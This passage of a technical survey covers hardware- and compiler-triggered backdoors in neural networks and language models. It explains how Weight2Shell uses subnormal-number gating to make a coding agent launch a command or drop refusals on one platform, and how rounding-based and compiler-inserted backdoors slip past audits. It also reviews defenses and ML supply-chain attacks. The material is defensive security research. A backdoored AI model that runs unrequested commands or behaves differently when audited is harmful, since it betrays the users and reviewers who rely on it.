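As in the tests by Möller and colleagues, these figures measure only whether the model still behaves differently on the two GPUs. If a defense made the model write the H200's character on both, the success rate would be zero. In the code experiment, a rate of zero could mean that the model writes vulnerable code on both GPUs or on neither. Anyone who uses these defenses should therefore retest the model on the platform where it will run.

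The researchers also did not consider attackers who plan for the defense, for example by recording the platforms' values in 32-bit arithmetic from the start. This would be harder, as the two pairs of processors with matching results suggest, but it may still be possible, since the hardware-triggered backdoors in image models also worked in 32-bit arithmetic.

The attack could also fail without anyone trying to stop it. The experiments processed one request at a time, but servers usually process many together, which can change the kernels and the rounding. It is not known how reliable FloatDoor's signal is under those conditions.

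### Weight2Shell and subnormal numbers

The most recent attack uses a coarser difference between machines. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by CertiK, a company that works mainly on blockchain security, describes a demonstration it gave at the SDC 2026 conference. CertiK's researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an altered Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Calculator app opened when the model ran on a Mac, but when it ran on a remote A100, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same cryptographic fingerprint, and the model contained no check for the device's name. Calculator was a harmless stand-in for any command the agent had permission to run.

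The difference comes from subnormal numbers, the smallest numbers that a floating-point format can store. An ordinary number in bfloat16 consists of a power of two multiplied by a value between 1 and 2, and the lowest power available is 2⁻¹²⁶. Subnormal numbers fill the space between that and zero in equal steps of 2⁻¹³³. Doubling one of them should be simple:

2⁻¹³⁰ = 8 × 2⁻¹³³

2 × 2⁻¹³⁰ = 16 × 2⁻¹³³ = 2⁻¹²⁹

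The format can store both numbers exactly, so nothing needs rounding. But subnormal numbers need special handling, which can be slow, and they almost never matter, so some systems replace them with zero. CertiK used PyTorch on both machines to double 4,096 values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰. The A100 gave the correct answer for every value, while the Mac, which had an M5 Max chip, always gave zero. The test doesn't show whether the values became zero when the Mac loaded them, multiplied them or stored the result.

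In all the earlier attacks that rely on rounding, the two machines' results agree to several digits and differ in the last few. Here, one machine keeps a small number that the other replaces with zero. This difference is probably more stable because it depends on a general rule for small numbers, not on the order in which a particular kernel adds up a long list. Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, a news report in Russian, says the behavior persisted when the team switched to other software for running the model, MLX-LM on the Mac and vLLM on the server.

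### How a gate changes the tool call

The feed-forward blocks of Qwen models contain gated neurons. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, such a block reads 5,120 numbers for each token and computes two values, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, for each of its 13,824 neurons. A neuron's output is

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*,

and the block then multiplies *a* by a column of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. If SiLU(*g*) is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, however large *u* is. SiLU returns extremely small numbers when its input is strongly negative. For *g* = −92, the result is about −10⁻³⁸, which is just inside the subnormal range. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that such a value becomes zero on the Mac but survives on the A100, so the neuron is active on only one of the machines.

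CertiK trained the model to request the tool, then trained the gate to suppress the request. The neuron is active on the A100 and blocks the tool call, but it is off on the Mac, so the call goes through. The malicious behavior is therefore the model's default and would presumably appear on any system that replaces subnormal numbers with zero. An auditor using a different machine might find it by chance.

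The number 2⁻¹²⁹ is about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹, so the model must multiply it by roughly 10³⁹ to change a logit by 1. Most of this amplification has to happen inside the neuron, through *u* and the output weights, because adding 10⁻³⁹ to a number of ordinary size in the residual stream would leave that number unchanged. If the gate works with values this small, the model must contain extremely large weights or intermediate values. A reviewer could look for these on any machine, without knowing the target platform or finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

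### What one demonstration establishes

CertiK disproved the common assumption that two machines with the same weights have the same model, using one well-documented counterexample. The counterexample also shows that the effect can extend to running a command on a user's computer, whereas earlier attacks had only changed labels or text.

A single greeting on two machines does not give a success rate, and other Apple and NVIDIA chips might behave differently. In a separate experiment on refusals, according to Antipov, the original Qwen2.5-14B refused all 20 selected requests on both machines. The altered model still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 replies on the A100 contained the usual phrases of refusal. With 18 further requests, the team found signs of refusal in 17 replies on the Mac and in none on the A100.

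The difference between the machines is too large to be chance. But the scoring program only checked for typical refusal phrases, so the A100's replies may not have been complete or useful to someone with bad intentions. The model behaved safely on the Mac and unsafely on the A100, the reverse of the Calculator experiment, which suggests that an attacker can choose which machine to target.

The Hacker News and Antipov reported the company's results but did not test the attack themselves. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of any of these attacks on language models.

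### What each attacker needs and what a test could find

All these attackers control only the weights or an adapter, which they publish for others to download. The attacks differ in what the attacker must know about the victim and in what has to happen once the model is running.

| Attack | What the attacker must know or have | What activates the backdoor | What a test on the deployed system could reveal |
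|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chosen inputs | The exact input, and a compiler and GPU that round like the victim's | Compilation and that input | One wrong answer, if the test includes the input |
| Wang and colleagues, learned trigger | A compiler and GPU that round like the victim's, and a way to deliver the trigger | Compilation and the trigger | Nothing unusual, unless the tester has the trigger |
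| FloatDoor | Access to the target platform and at least one other | The platform alone | Much more vulnerable code than on other platforms |
| Weight2Shell | How the target system handles subnormal numbers | The platform and an ordinary-looking request | Missing refusals or an unexpected tool call |

Removing the input trigger helps the attacker reach every user of a platform, but it also makes the backdoor easier to find on that platform. At the rates Loose and colleagues measured, a reviewer who gave the model 20 of the difficult programming tasks would expect about ten vulnerable solutions on the A100 and three on the H200. The reviewer would only have to use the right GPU and scan the code, without guessing a trigger.

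Antipov reports that CertiK recommends auditing a model on the system where it will run, limiting what agents may do, and repeating the tests whenever the hardware, drivers or software change. Of these measures, only limiting permissions still helps if the audit misses the backdoor, because an agent that can't run commands can't open Calculator or a more harmful program.

Testing on several unrelated platforms might also help against FloatDoor. The code experiment covered only the two GPUs on which the researchers had trained the model. A third platform rounds differently, so its signal might or might not activate the backdoor. If it did, the model could write vulnerable code on a platform the attacker had not intended to target.

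To evade such tests, an attacker could train the model to misbehave only when it runs on the target platform and the prompt contains a certain phrase. A reviewer would then need both the right GPU and the right phrase to trigger the backdoor. Loose and colleagues did not try this, but their training method seems to allow it because it accepts any set of prompts and answers.

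## How a compiled model can be checked against its source

To check for a backdoor without guessing the phrase and GPU that trigger it, a reviewer could compare the compiled model with its source and show that they compute the same function. Several tools do some version of this, although their developers mostly wanted to find ordinary compiler bugs or study how thieves could steal models.

Comparing a compiled model's outputs with those of its source is difficult because even honest compilation changes the last digits of the model's scores. Requiring exact equality would reject nearly every compiled model, but allowing small differences may let through the ones an attacker uses.

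### Testing compilers with random models

Differential testing gives the same program to two implementations and looks for differences in their output. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to TVM, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. The tool generates a small computation graph, with ten operations by default, then compiles it, runs the compiled version and compares the output with PyTorch's.

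Most randomly assembled graphs are useless as tests. The output of each operation has to fit the next one, so NNSmith uses a constraint solver to choose matching sizes. Random models can also produce infinities or "not a number", which two correct implementations may handle differently. With PyTorch's default weights, such values appeared in 56.8% of random models with 20 operations. NNSmith adjusts the weights and inputs until these values disappear, which worked for 98% of the models.

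In seven months the tool found 72 new bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT and 10 in the PyTorch component that exports models to ONNX. Of these, 55 caused crashes and 17 produced wrong results without any warning. In one of them, TVM simplified

(⌊(*x* mod *y*) / *i*⌋ × *i*) mod *z* to (*x* mod *y*) mod *z*.

For *x* = 7, *y* = 10, *i* = 4 and *z* = 10, the original gives 4 and the simplified version gives 7.

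The tester has to decide how large a difference in outputs counts as a bug. Liu, Tan and colleagues measured differences relative to the size of the outputs and set a high tolerance, but some false alarms remained. One came from a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, followed by an operation that rounds down. For a large input, the compiled sigmoid could return exactly 1 while PyTorch returned a number just below it, which rounded down to 0. The researchers learned to recognize such patterns and filter them out.

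When looking for bugs, testers can reasonably discard a mismatch between the source and compiled models as a false alarm if it comes from an ordinary rounding difference combined with a sharp cutoff, since the compiler is working correctly. But an attacker can create the same combination deliberately, and DcL-BD relies on it.

A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem. A tolerance of zero would flag even the models without backdoors that Chen and colleagues compiled. Even a loose tolerance would catch the attacked model on an image with the trigger, because compilation changes its final scores so much, but the tester would need the trigger.

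Random tests are also unlikely to expose a malicious compiler. They would almost never contain ImpNet's 300-bit image trigger, and a compiler that has to recognize the kind of model it is processing can leave random ten-operation graphs unmodified. The tests also miss much of the compiler's code, reaching 18.6% of the branches in TVM and 17.9% in ONNX Runtime after four hours. Some of the untested code, such as debugging code, isn't involved in compiling models, but an attacker could hide malicious code in the rest.

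Chen and colleagues list more than a dozen later testing tools. PolyJuice rewrites a graph into equivalent graphs and checks whether the compiler treats them alike. Tracne traces numerical deviations in TVM to the step that caused them, which could help a defender decide which optimization to turn off. The list covers crashes, logical errors and numerical drift. Chen and colleagues found no earlier work that treated deviations introduced by an honest compiler as a way to plant a backdoor.

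### Turning a compiler pass into a question for a solver

Testing covers one input at a time. Translation validation instead tries to prove that a particular compilation preserved the model's behavior on every input, including any that contain a trigger. A tool called mlir-tv, released in 2022, does this for MLIR, which TensorFlow and other frameworks use. It takes the program before and after a compiler pass, translates each into a logical formula, and passes a question to a solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically:

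Is there an input *x* for which before(*x*) ≠ after(*x*)?

If the solver finds such an input, the pass changed the model. If it proves that none exists, the pass was correct, at least according to the rules of arithmetic that the tool uses. (The real question makes an exception for inputs on which the original program has no defined behavior.)

Describing every bit of every floating-point operation would make these questions too hard, so mlir-tv represents numbers with short labels. Suppose a pass changes *a* + *b* to *b* + *a*. The two programs share *a* and *b*, and each computes one sum, so at most four different numbers can occur, and two bits are enough to label them. The tool also replaces addition with an unknown function that has only a few known properties, such as giving the same result when its inputs are swapped. If no function with those properties can make the programs differ,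 real addition can't either. In the developers' own tests, this simplified approach was 13.6 times faster on average than modeling floating-point arithmetic exactly.

Some correct compiler passes fail the check because they rely on a property the simplified version leaves out. The tool then adds detail to that version and repeats the check.

mlir-tv's developers ran it on MLIR's test suite of 2,467 function pairs. It validated 433 of them, ran out of time on 8 and reported a failure for another 8. Most of the others presumably used operations that it doesn't support. Some of its findings were real errors. For example, MLIR simplified *x* + 0 to *x*, which is wrong when *x* is negative zero, because floating-point arithmetic treats −0 and +0 as separate values and −0 + 0 gives +0. MLIR's developers corrected this after receiving the report.

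The tool also checked seven passes on three small neural networks. Its developers had first split the networks into functions of about ten instructions and allowed for the known problem with zeros. The tool validated all seven passes for a text classifier, but it failed on the last two for the image networks SqueezeNet and MobileNet because of unsupported operations.

Translation validation should work well against a malicious compiler. The solver doesn't have to guess ImpNet's trigger, because it looks for any input on which the outputs differ. Even if it ran out of time before finding one, the added operations would prevent it from proving the two versions equivalent. The tool gets no hints from the compiler, so the compiler can't mislead it. But the reviewer can catch the backdoor only by checking the pass in which the attacker adds it, and mlir-tv covers only the upper levels of compilation,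 well above machine code. Reviewers who see many failures from unsupported operations might also dismiss the one caused by a backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested translation validation on ImpNet.

mlir-tv offers little protection against a malicious model. It has an encoding that accepts reordered sums by treating two sums of the same numbers as equal in any order, and DcL-BD exploits the rounding difference that this encoding ignores. The tool can model rounding exactly instead, but it would then also reject many legitimate optimizations. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that existing verification tools don't fit the problem, and they proposed future work on tools that verify the size of numerical deviations.

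Such a tool could support a simple guarantee. Suppose it proved that compilation never changes any logit by more than *ε*. The highest logit could then fall by at most *ε* and the second-highest could rise by at most *ε*, so the prediction could not change as long as

highest logit − second-highest logit > 2*ε*.

If compilation could change each logit by at most *ε* = 0.00001, and "cat" led "dog" by 2.2 in the source model, the compiled model would certainly predict "cat". No small *ε* could hold for a model with DcL-BD, because a trigger shifts some logits by whole units, so failure to establish a small bound would itself be a warning. But worst-case bounds tend to grow with every layer, so a deep network without a backdoor might also fail the test, which would make failure weak evidence of a backdoor.

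### Covering the rest of the compiler

A model compiled with TVM passes through several intermediate representations, and a proof about one establishes nothing about the next. Other validation tools check different parts of the compilation from graph to machine code.

*Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages* (Clément, 2022) presents a validator for Halide, a language for image and tensor programs. Halide's compiler rearranges loops, much as TVM does. The compiler adds a note linking each array assignment to its definition in the original program, and the validator uses these links to build its proof. The method handled complete Halide benchmarks, but it requires a compiler that supplies the notes, whereas mlir-tv needs nothing extra from the compiler.

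*A Systematic Translation Validation Framework for MLIR-Based Compilers* (2024) also compares pairs of MLIR programs with a solver. Melchert (2025) validated every major stage of an application compiler, from the original code through an intermediate representation to the hardware design. The validator relies on the compiler's own schedule of operations to decide when two stages should agree. Of these projects, this one comes closest to validating a complete chain, but it is a case study of a single specialized compiler.

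Programmers already use a validator called Alive2 for LLVM, which handles the last step to machine code. According to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times and checks numbers of fixed widths. The digit reader's inner loop runs 784 times, so a proof about the first few repetitions would leave most of the sum unchecked.

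Proof assistants such as Lean can handle loops of any length, but experts have had to write the proofs by hand. The 2026 paper uses language models to automate the proof writing. This suits a security check because Lean rejects faulty proofs, so users don't have to trust the language model. They still have to trust the formal description of what each program means.

The developers of a verified compiler prove once that it translates every program correctly, so each model would not need a separate proof. Such a compiler exists for C. Clifford and colleagues point out that software checked its proofs, so users must trust that software instead. TVM, torch.compile, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT have no comparable proof, and outsiders could hardly write one for TensorRT because its source code is closed.

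Even a proof of correctness would stop DcL-BD only if "correct" meant that the compiled model rounds exactly as the source model does. The compiler could then no longer use many of the rearrangements that make compiled models fast.

### Rebuilding the model from machine code

A reviewer who has only the compiled program can't compare intermediate representations. The reviewer can instead try to recover the computation graph and weights by decompiling the machine code, and then compare them with the source model.

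*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents a decompiler called BTD. A trained classifier first identifies the operation that each function in the machine code performs, such as a convolution. BTD then runs the program and records which areas of memory each function reads and writes, which shows how the operations connect. Finally, it derives a formula for what each function calculates. For a convolution, the formula is a long sum of products, and BTD uses the memory addresses in it to work out the size of the layer and the location of its weights.

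Testing BTD on 65 programs from three compilers (TVM, Glow and NNFusion) took 60 hours. The researchers rebuilt the recovered models, compiled them again, and compared the new programs with the old ones. The results matched on every test input except for ResNet18. With TVM's optimizations turned off, automatic rules corrected the errors in that model. With full optimization, TVM had stored the weights of one convolution in an unusual order, and BTD misplaced about 73,000 of the network's 11.7 million parameters. The researchers had to consult the original model to fix this.

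A defender usually also has the original model, so they would find such errors more easily than a thief would, but they could also "correct" a real alteration by mistake. The researchers also counted two programs as matching when their scores differed by a negligible rounding error, and in one test with PyTorch they allowed a difference of 0.0001. That is reasonable for recovering a model, but it allows the kind of deviation DcL-BD depends on.

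Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, found that BTD's classifier was less reliable than it had seemed. About 57.9% of its training data for TVM also appeared in the test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, it correctly identified an average of 55% to 80% of operations, depending on the compiler and its version, compared with the close to 100% reported in the original paper. BTD could still rebuild the models exactly after someone corrected the misidentified operations, but correcting them took a lot of time.

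NeuroDeX gives the decompiled code to the language model GPT-4o and combines its output with recordings of the running program. It identified 99.22% of operations in programs compiled with TVM and 97.62% in those compiled with Glow, and it works on both ARM and Intel processors. Eight of the 96 programs contained quantized models, which earlier decompilers did not handle. The models recovered from these eight gave the same top answer as the originals only 72% of the time, which may be enough for someone stealing a model but can't establish that a deployed model matches its source.

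A rough reconstruction could still expose ImpNet, because the reviewer would be looking for an extra path from input to output. Both decompilers need to record a run on only one valid input, since an ordinary network performs all its operations on every image. A network with ImpNet's backdoor does too, because the backdoor's switch is a multiplication rather than an "if". A malicious compiler that used a real "if" could keep the attacker's branch from running during the recording. NeuroDeX's list of supported operations doesn't include the exact comparisons in ImpNet's detector, so it would probably mislabel or fail to identify them, and a person would then have to investigate.

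These are predictions, because both teams tested only compilers that don't insert backdoors. Liu, Yuan and colleagues expected deliberately disguised code to interfere with their method and left it to future work. BTD also doesn't work on GPU code, but TVM's GPU builds may need less decompiling because they come with a library that contains detailed information about the model.

Even a perfect decompiler could mislead a reviewer checking for DcL-BD. It would recover a graph with no added operations and the weights the attacker chose. If the reviewer then ran that graph in PyTorch, the rounding would change again and the backdoor might disappear.

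### Running two builds side by side

A defender can adapt diverse double-compiling to models by compiling the source model with two independent compilers and comparing what the builds produce.

Wheeler's test compares machine code bit for bit. That comparison would fail for a neural network because two builds round their logits differently. The defender can therefore only compare the predictions or check whether the logits are close.

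If one compiler contains ImpNet and the other is clean, the backdoored build labels a cat photograph with the trigger "lion", while the clean build labels it "tabby cat". The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to run both builds on the inputs that users send. Comparing the builds fails if both compilers contain the same backdoor or share a corrupted component. Two neural network compilers can both rely on LLVM, for example, or on the same library from a chip's manufacturer.

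With a malicious model, the outcome depends on how far the backdoor spreads. When Chen and colleagues aimed a backdoor at a single combination of compiler and hardware, the targeted build must have disagreed with any of the other five on at least

99.79% − 10.80% = 88.99%

of triggered images. But with their VGG19 backdoor that worked in all six builds, any two of them would agree on the wrong answer.

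Eager execution of the source model is a better reference, because the attacker had to make the source model behave well to get it past the reviewers. For hardware-dependent backdoors such as FloatDoor, the reference also has to run on a different type of chip.

The two builds can disagree even when the model has no backdoor. At the highest rate that Chen and colleagues measured for such models, 0.06%, a service that handles a million images a day would get about 600 false alarms daily. Most of these should be near-ties, so the defender could ignore a disagreement unless each build scores its own answer clearly above the other's. This rule would still raise alarms for ImpNet and probably for DcL-BD, but it would miss the hardware-triggered backdoors, which rely on near-ties. In a safety-critical system, it would be wiser to send every near-tie to a person, whether or not the builds agree.

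Text is harder to compare because one changed token can alter the rest of a reply. The defender can avoid this problem by giving the deployed model's reply to the reference model and checking whether the reference model gives each token a high score. This is faster than generating a second reply because the reference model can process the whole reply at once.

For images, running a second build roughly doubles the computation, and eager execution may cost more than that. Checking only a random sample is cheaper. If the defender checks 1% of requests, a single use of the backdoor escapes 99% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 uses gets checked is

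1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sampling is therefore better at catching an attacker who needs the backdoor repeatedly than one who needs it once.

### Repeatable and identical arithmetic

These comparisons would be much simpler if rounding never varied. Getting the same result every time on one platform is a separate goal from getting the same result on every platform.

Even the first goal takes some work on a busy server, because the batch size varies with demand and affects the rounding, so the same question can get different answers depending on how many other people are using the service. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding the numbers in the same order for every batch size.

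Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different replies. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

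With this kind of repeatability, an investigator can rerun a logged request on the same kind of machine and expect the same text. A different reply would be evidence that someone had changed the model or the software. But repeatability doesn't show that the compiled model matches its source, since a backdoor can also work the same way every time. Repeatability could even help the attacker, because DcL-BD and FloatDoor should both benefit from predictable rounding.

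If eager execution, the compiled model and every type of GPU produced bit-identical logits, these attacks would have no rounding differences to exploit, and an attacker could not choose weights that make the model behave differently depending on which one was running. ImpNet would still work, because its detector doesn't depend on rounding. But comparing two builds would no longer produce false alarms, so any difference would deserve an investigation.

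To achieve this, the platforms have to agree on the order of addition, when to round a multiplication followed by an addition, how to compute functions such as SiLU, and whether to keep subnormal numbers. Order doesn't affect integer sums, which are exact as long as the total doesn't overflow. A defender could therefore quantize the model to integers, but quantization may itself activate a backdoor.

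Higher precision reduces the numerical differences between the source and compiled models but does not eliminate them, so using 32-bit arithmetic does not prevent attacks designed for it, such as DcL-BD. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 also takes twice the memory.

The table compares these methods for the two kinds of attacker. "Malicious model" here means one designed to exploit rounding in an honest toolchain.

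| Method | Malicious compiler | Malicious model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing with random models | Finds ordinary bugs but is unlikely to hit a rare trigger | Does not test the model itself | High tolerance and partial coverage of the compiler |
| Translation validation | Should expose added operations in any pass it covers | Accepts the reordering that the attack exploits | Many unsupported operations, and no complete chain for popular compilers |
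| Verified compiler | Prevents the attack if the installed binary is the verified one | Helps only if the proof covers rounding | No such proof for the popular compilers |
| Decompilation | Could reveal an extra path through the graph | Recovers a graph with nothing added | Untested on malicious compilers |
| Two builds compared on live inputs | Detects triggered inputs unless both builds share the backdoor | Works best with eager execution on another type of chip as the reference | About twice the computation, and false alarms at near-ties |
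| Repeatable results on one platform | Helps investigators reproduce an incident | Also makes the backdoor more predictable | About 60% slower in one test |
| Identical results on all platforms | Allows exact comparison of two builds | Removes the rounding differences | Not available for whole networks on mixed hardware |

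## Which parts of the toolchain have to be trusted

People who use a compiled model have to trust every part of the toolchain that can change its behavior after their last effective check. If they check only the source model, they have to trust the converter, the compiler, the software that runs the compiled model, and the chip. A later check shortens this list but adds the tool that performs the check.

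### Where a backdoor enters and where a check can find it

Clifford and colleagues mapped the machine learning pipeline to show why most defenses miss ImpNet. Their map has 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor, lettered A to X, and 24 where a defender could look for one, numbered 1 to 24. Eleven of the insertion points concern the data, architecture and training, twelve cover the steps and components from conversion to the chip, and the last is the input.

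The map puts BadNets at A, the original data. ImpNet is at I, where the compiler optimizes the graph IR and lowers it to the operator IR. DeepPayload is at V, the finished machine code, and Subnet Replacement is at W, the operating system.

Suppose a developer compiles the digit reader with a copy of TVM that contains ImpNet. A reviewer who examines the training data (points 1 to 7), the architecture (9) and the trained weights (16) will find no backdoor, however closely they look, because the compiler inserts it later, when it rewrites the graph. The backdoor then passes into the operator IR (12), the backend IR (13) and the machine code (21). Each lowering replaces named operations with loops and then instructions, so a reviewer who checks these later stages is less likely to recognize the backdoor. This is why the researchers concluded that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors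 only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. An attacker who edits the finished machine code, as in DeepPayload, would evade even a reviewer who had checked every IR.

The map lists the compiler's source code as an inspection point (10) but not the compiler's binary, although Thompson's attack is visible only in the binary. It also omits the compilers used during training, which the malicious ONNX Runtime extension in *(A)iSpy* later exploited.

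The rounding attacks fit the map less neatly, because the attacker acts at one point and the misbehavior starts at another. In DcL-BD, a reviewer at point 16 has the attacker's weights, but they cause no misbehavior before compilation. In the 2024 version of the map, Clifford and colleagues used a separate color for backdoors that are present at one point but detectable only at a later one. DcL-BD belongs in that category, at least for behavioral tests, which have to come after the step that activates the backdoor.

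The table summarizes the part of the map between the converter and the chip. It also adds compiler extensions and vendors' kernel libraries, which became important in the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

| Part | Who controls it | What it could change | What could clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model converter | Framework developers | Operations in the graph | Automatic comparison of the exported graph with the intended one |
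| Quantization tool | Its developers, or a volunteer who publishes the quantized file | The weights, through edits or ordinary rounding | Repeating the quantization exactly, and testing the result |
| Neural network compiler | Maintainers and contributors | Any operation, including an added trigger detector | A source audit plus evidence that the binary comes from that source, or translation validation |
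| Compiler extensions | Anyone who can publish a package | Whatever the host tool lets them reach | A source audit and limits on access |
| Ordinary compiler, such as GCC or LLVM | Maintainers or a vendor | The neural network compiler itself, and often the final machine code | Diverse double-compiling |
| Kernel libraries, such as cuBLAS | Usually the chip's manufacturer | The results of matrix multiplications, including their rounding | Comparison with another library |
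| Runtime and operating system | The developer, the device's owner or a cloud company | The graph, or the weights in memory | Attestation of the loaded software, and checks on memory |
| Chip | The manufacturer, though a cloud company may choose the type | Weights, answers and rounding | Attestation of the type, but no routine test of the circuits |

A malicious model can exploit rounding in an authentic kernel library, so a component can matter even if no one has tampered with it. Loose and colleagues list fine-tuning, quantization and compilation as steps that can activate hidden behavior. A defender who fine-tunes a model to remove a backdoor should therefore test it again afterward.

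### How far the comparison with Thompson goes

Thompson's compiler and ImpNet both put a backdoor into a program whose source looks clean. The C compiler compiles itself, so Thompson's had to reinsert its own alterations or the next rebuild would have removed them. But an ordinary C++ compiler builds TVM, the model compiler that ImpNet alters, so a developer can remove ImpNet by rebuilding TVM from clean source with an uncompromised C++ compiler.

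For the backdoor to survive that rebuild, an attacker would have to corrupt a lower-level tool. A corrupted C++ compiler, for example, could recognize TVM's source code and add ImpNet to the binary. Because the C++ compiler does compile itself, this attack would need Thompson's self-reproducing code. The source code of the model, TVM and the C++ compiler could then all be clean. Nobody appears to have built such an attack. It would be harder than the published demonstration, which changed a Python function that a C++ compiler never processes.

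An ordinary compiler such as Clang or GCC can affect a model even without an attack. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied llama.cpp, which quantizes many of the models people run at home. They built it with Clang on an Apple M4 and with GCC on a Linux machine, then used each build to quantize the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into four formats. The two builds produced different files for three of them.

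The cause was how the compilers handled *a* × *b* + *c*. Clang compiled it for the Apple chip as one instruction with a single rounding, while the GCC build rounded twice. This difference could change which scale the quantizer chose as best, so the weights stored in a model file depended on how the quantizer was compiled. When Liu and Tsai turned off this compiler optimization, all four formats matched.

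Diverse double-compiling could be adapted to this arrangement. A tester would build TVM from audited source with two unrelated C++ compilers. The two copies of TVM would contain different machine code but should translate the digit reader into the same program. If both results matched the developer's file bit for bit, that file could contain a backdoor added by a corrupted copy of TVM only if both C++ compilers had inserted the same backdoor into TVM. The tester would also have to build LLVM from source, because TVM uses it for the last step. The llama.cpp result suggests that the files might not match at first even without a backdoor, because TVM also does arithmetic while it compiles, for example when it folds constants.

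The comparison with Thompson doesn't fit rounding-based attacks, because Chen and colleagues used official compilers and the attacker in their scenario is the model's supplier. Ordinary software has closer precedents. Clifford and colleagues cite David (2018), who showed how an attacker could exploit a bug in Microsoft's Macro Assembler to introduce a backdoor. They also cite D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), who found that even a correct optimization can break a security guarantee in the source code. For example, a programmer may overwrite a password with zeros once the program no longer needs it, and the compiler may delete that step because nothing reads the zeros. Diverse double-compiling would find no tampering in the compiler in either this case or DcL-BD, and the problem would remain.

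### Attacks on machine learning packages

Attackers have compromised machine learning software several times since 2022. The best-documented early case involved a compiler component, but the attacker did not use it to alter models.

In December 2022 someone uploaded a fake version of PyTorch's torchtriton package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. PyTorch distributed the real torchtriton, a version of the Triton compiler that torch.compile uses to generate GPU code, from a separate collection. When Python's usual installer found the name in both places, it installed the PyPI package. According to PyTorch (2022), this affected people who used that installer to get the Linux nightly build (the daily test version) between December 25 and 30. The stable releases were not affected.

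The fake package ran an extra program whenever Python code imported Triton. The program collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables (which often hold passwords), SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them out disguised as encrypted DNS queries. PyTorch renamed its component pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The person who made the fake package later said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

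Several similar attacks followed in 2026. LiteLLM, a library that connects software to many companies' language models, was attacked twice. In the first attack, a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system installed the bad version of Trivy automatically, and the attackers then published two malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for only 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the incident affected 2,500 organizations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is a reconstruction and needs independent verification. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the later attack, dates the first attack to March.

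On April 30, attackers took over a publisher's account and released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) describes code that appeared to harvest credentials. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that the code published infected versions of other packages, so it could spread from one developer to the next.

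The second attack on LiteLLM, on October 21, matters most for questions about signing. LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces it to a master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. According to *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), which summarizes the company's report, the attacker then pointed the official release system at a lookalike repository, and the system built, signed and published the malicious version. LiteLLM had already reorganized its release process after the March attack.

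The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 package was on PyPI for less than two hours. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the package installed a startup file that ran the malware with every Python program on the machine, even those that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware stole cloud credentials, browser passwords and the keys to companies' AI accounts. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) reports that it could also load further code from a remote server.

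In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and published two versions that stole logins within about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

None of these accounts describes a backdoor inserted into a model, through compilation or otherwise. The attackers may have chosen to steal credentials because these are useful immediately, whereas a model backdoor is useful only if the attacker can later present the trigger to the deployed model. Still, whoever uploaded the false torchtriton controlled code inside a neural network compiler on other people's machines and could have changed what the compiler generated. The credentials stolen in the later attacks could also help someone publish a malicious release of a compiler.

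### What a signature on the weights covers

Suppose a developer trains the digit reader, compiles it with TVM, and publishes the compiled program. The developer can sign the program by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signing the hash with a secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the signing system Sigstore does this for models and datasets.

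Suppose the fingerprint of the trained weights starts with 3f9a and that of the compiled program starts with b71c. The developer signs 3f9a. A customer who downloads the program can calculate b71c but has no signature for it. The signature on 3f9a would be valid even if the program contained the ImpNet backdoor. The customer cannot work out the fingerprint of an untampered program from 3f9a, and can only learn it by repeating the compilation.

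If the developer also signed b71c, the customer would know that the program came from somebody with the developer's key and hadn't been changed since. This would expose an attack like DeepPayload, which edits the program after release. It would not show that b71c is a faithful translation of 3f9a, because a developer with a corrupted compiler would sign its output without knowing it was corrupted. If a volunteer does the conversion, as often happens with quantized models, the two signatures come from different people, and neither shows that one file was made from the other.

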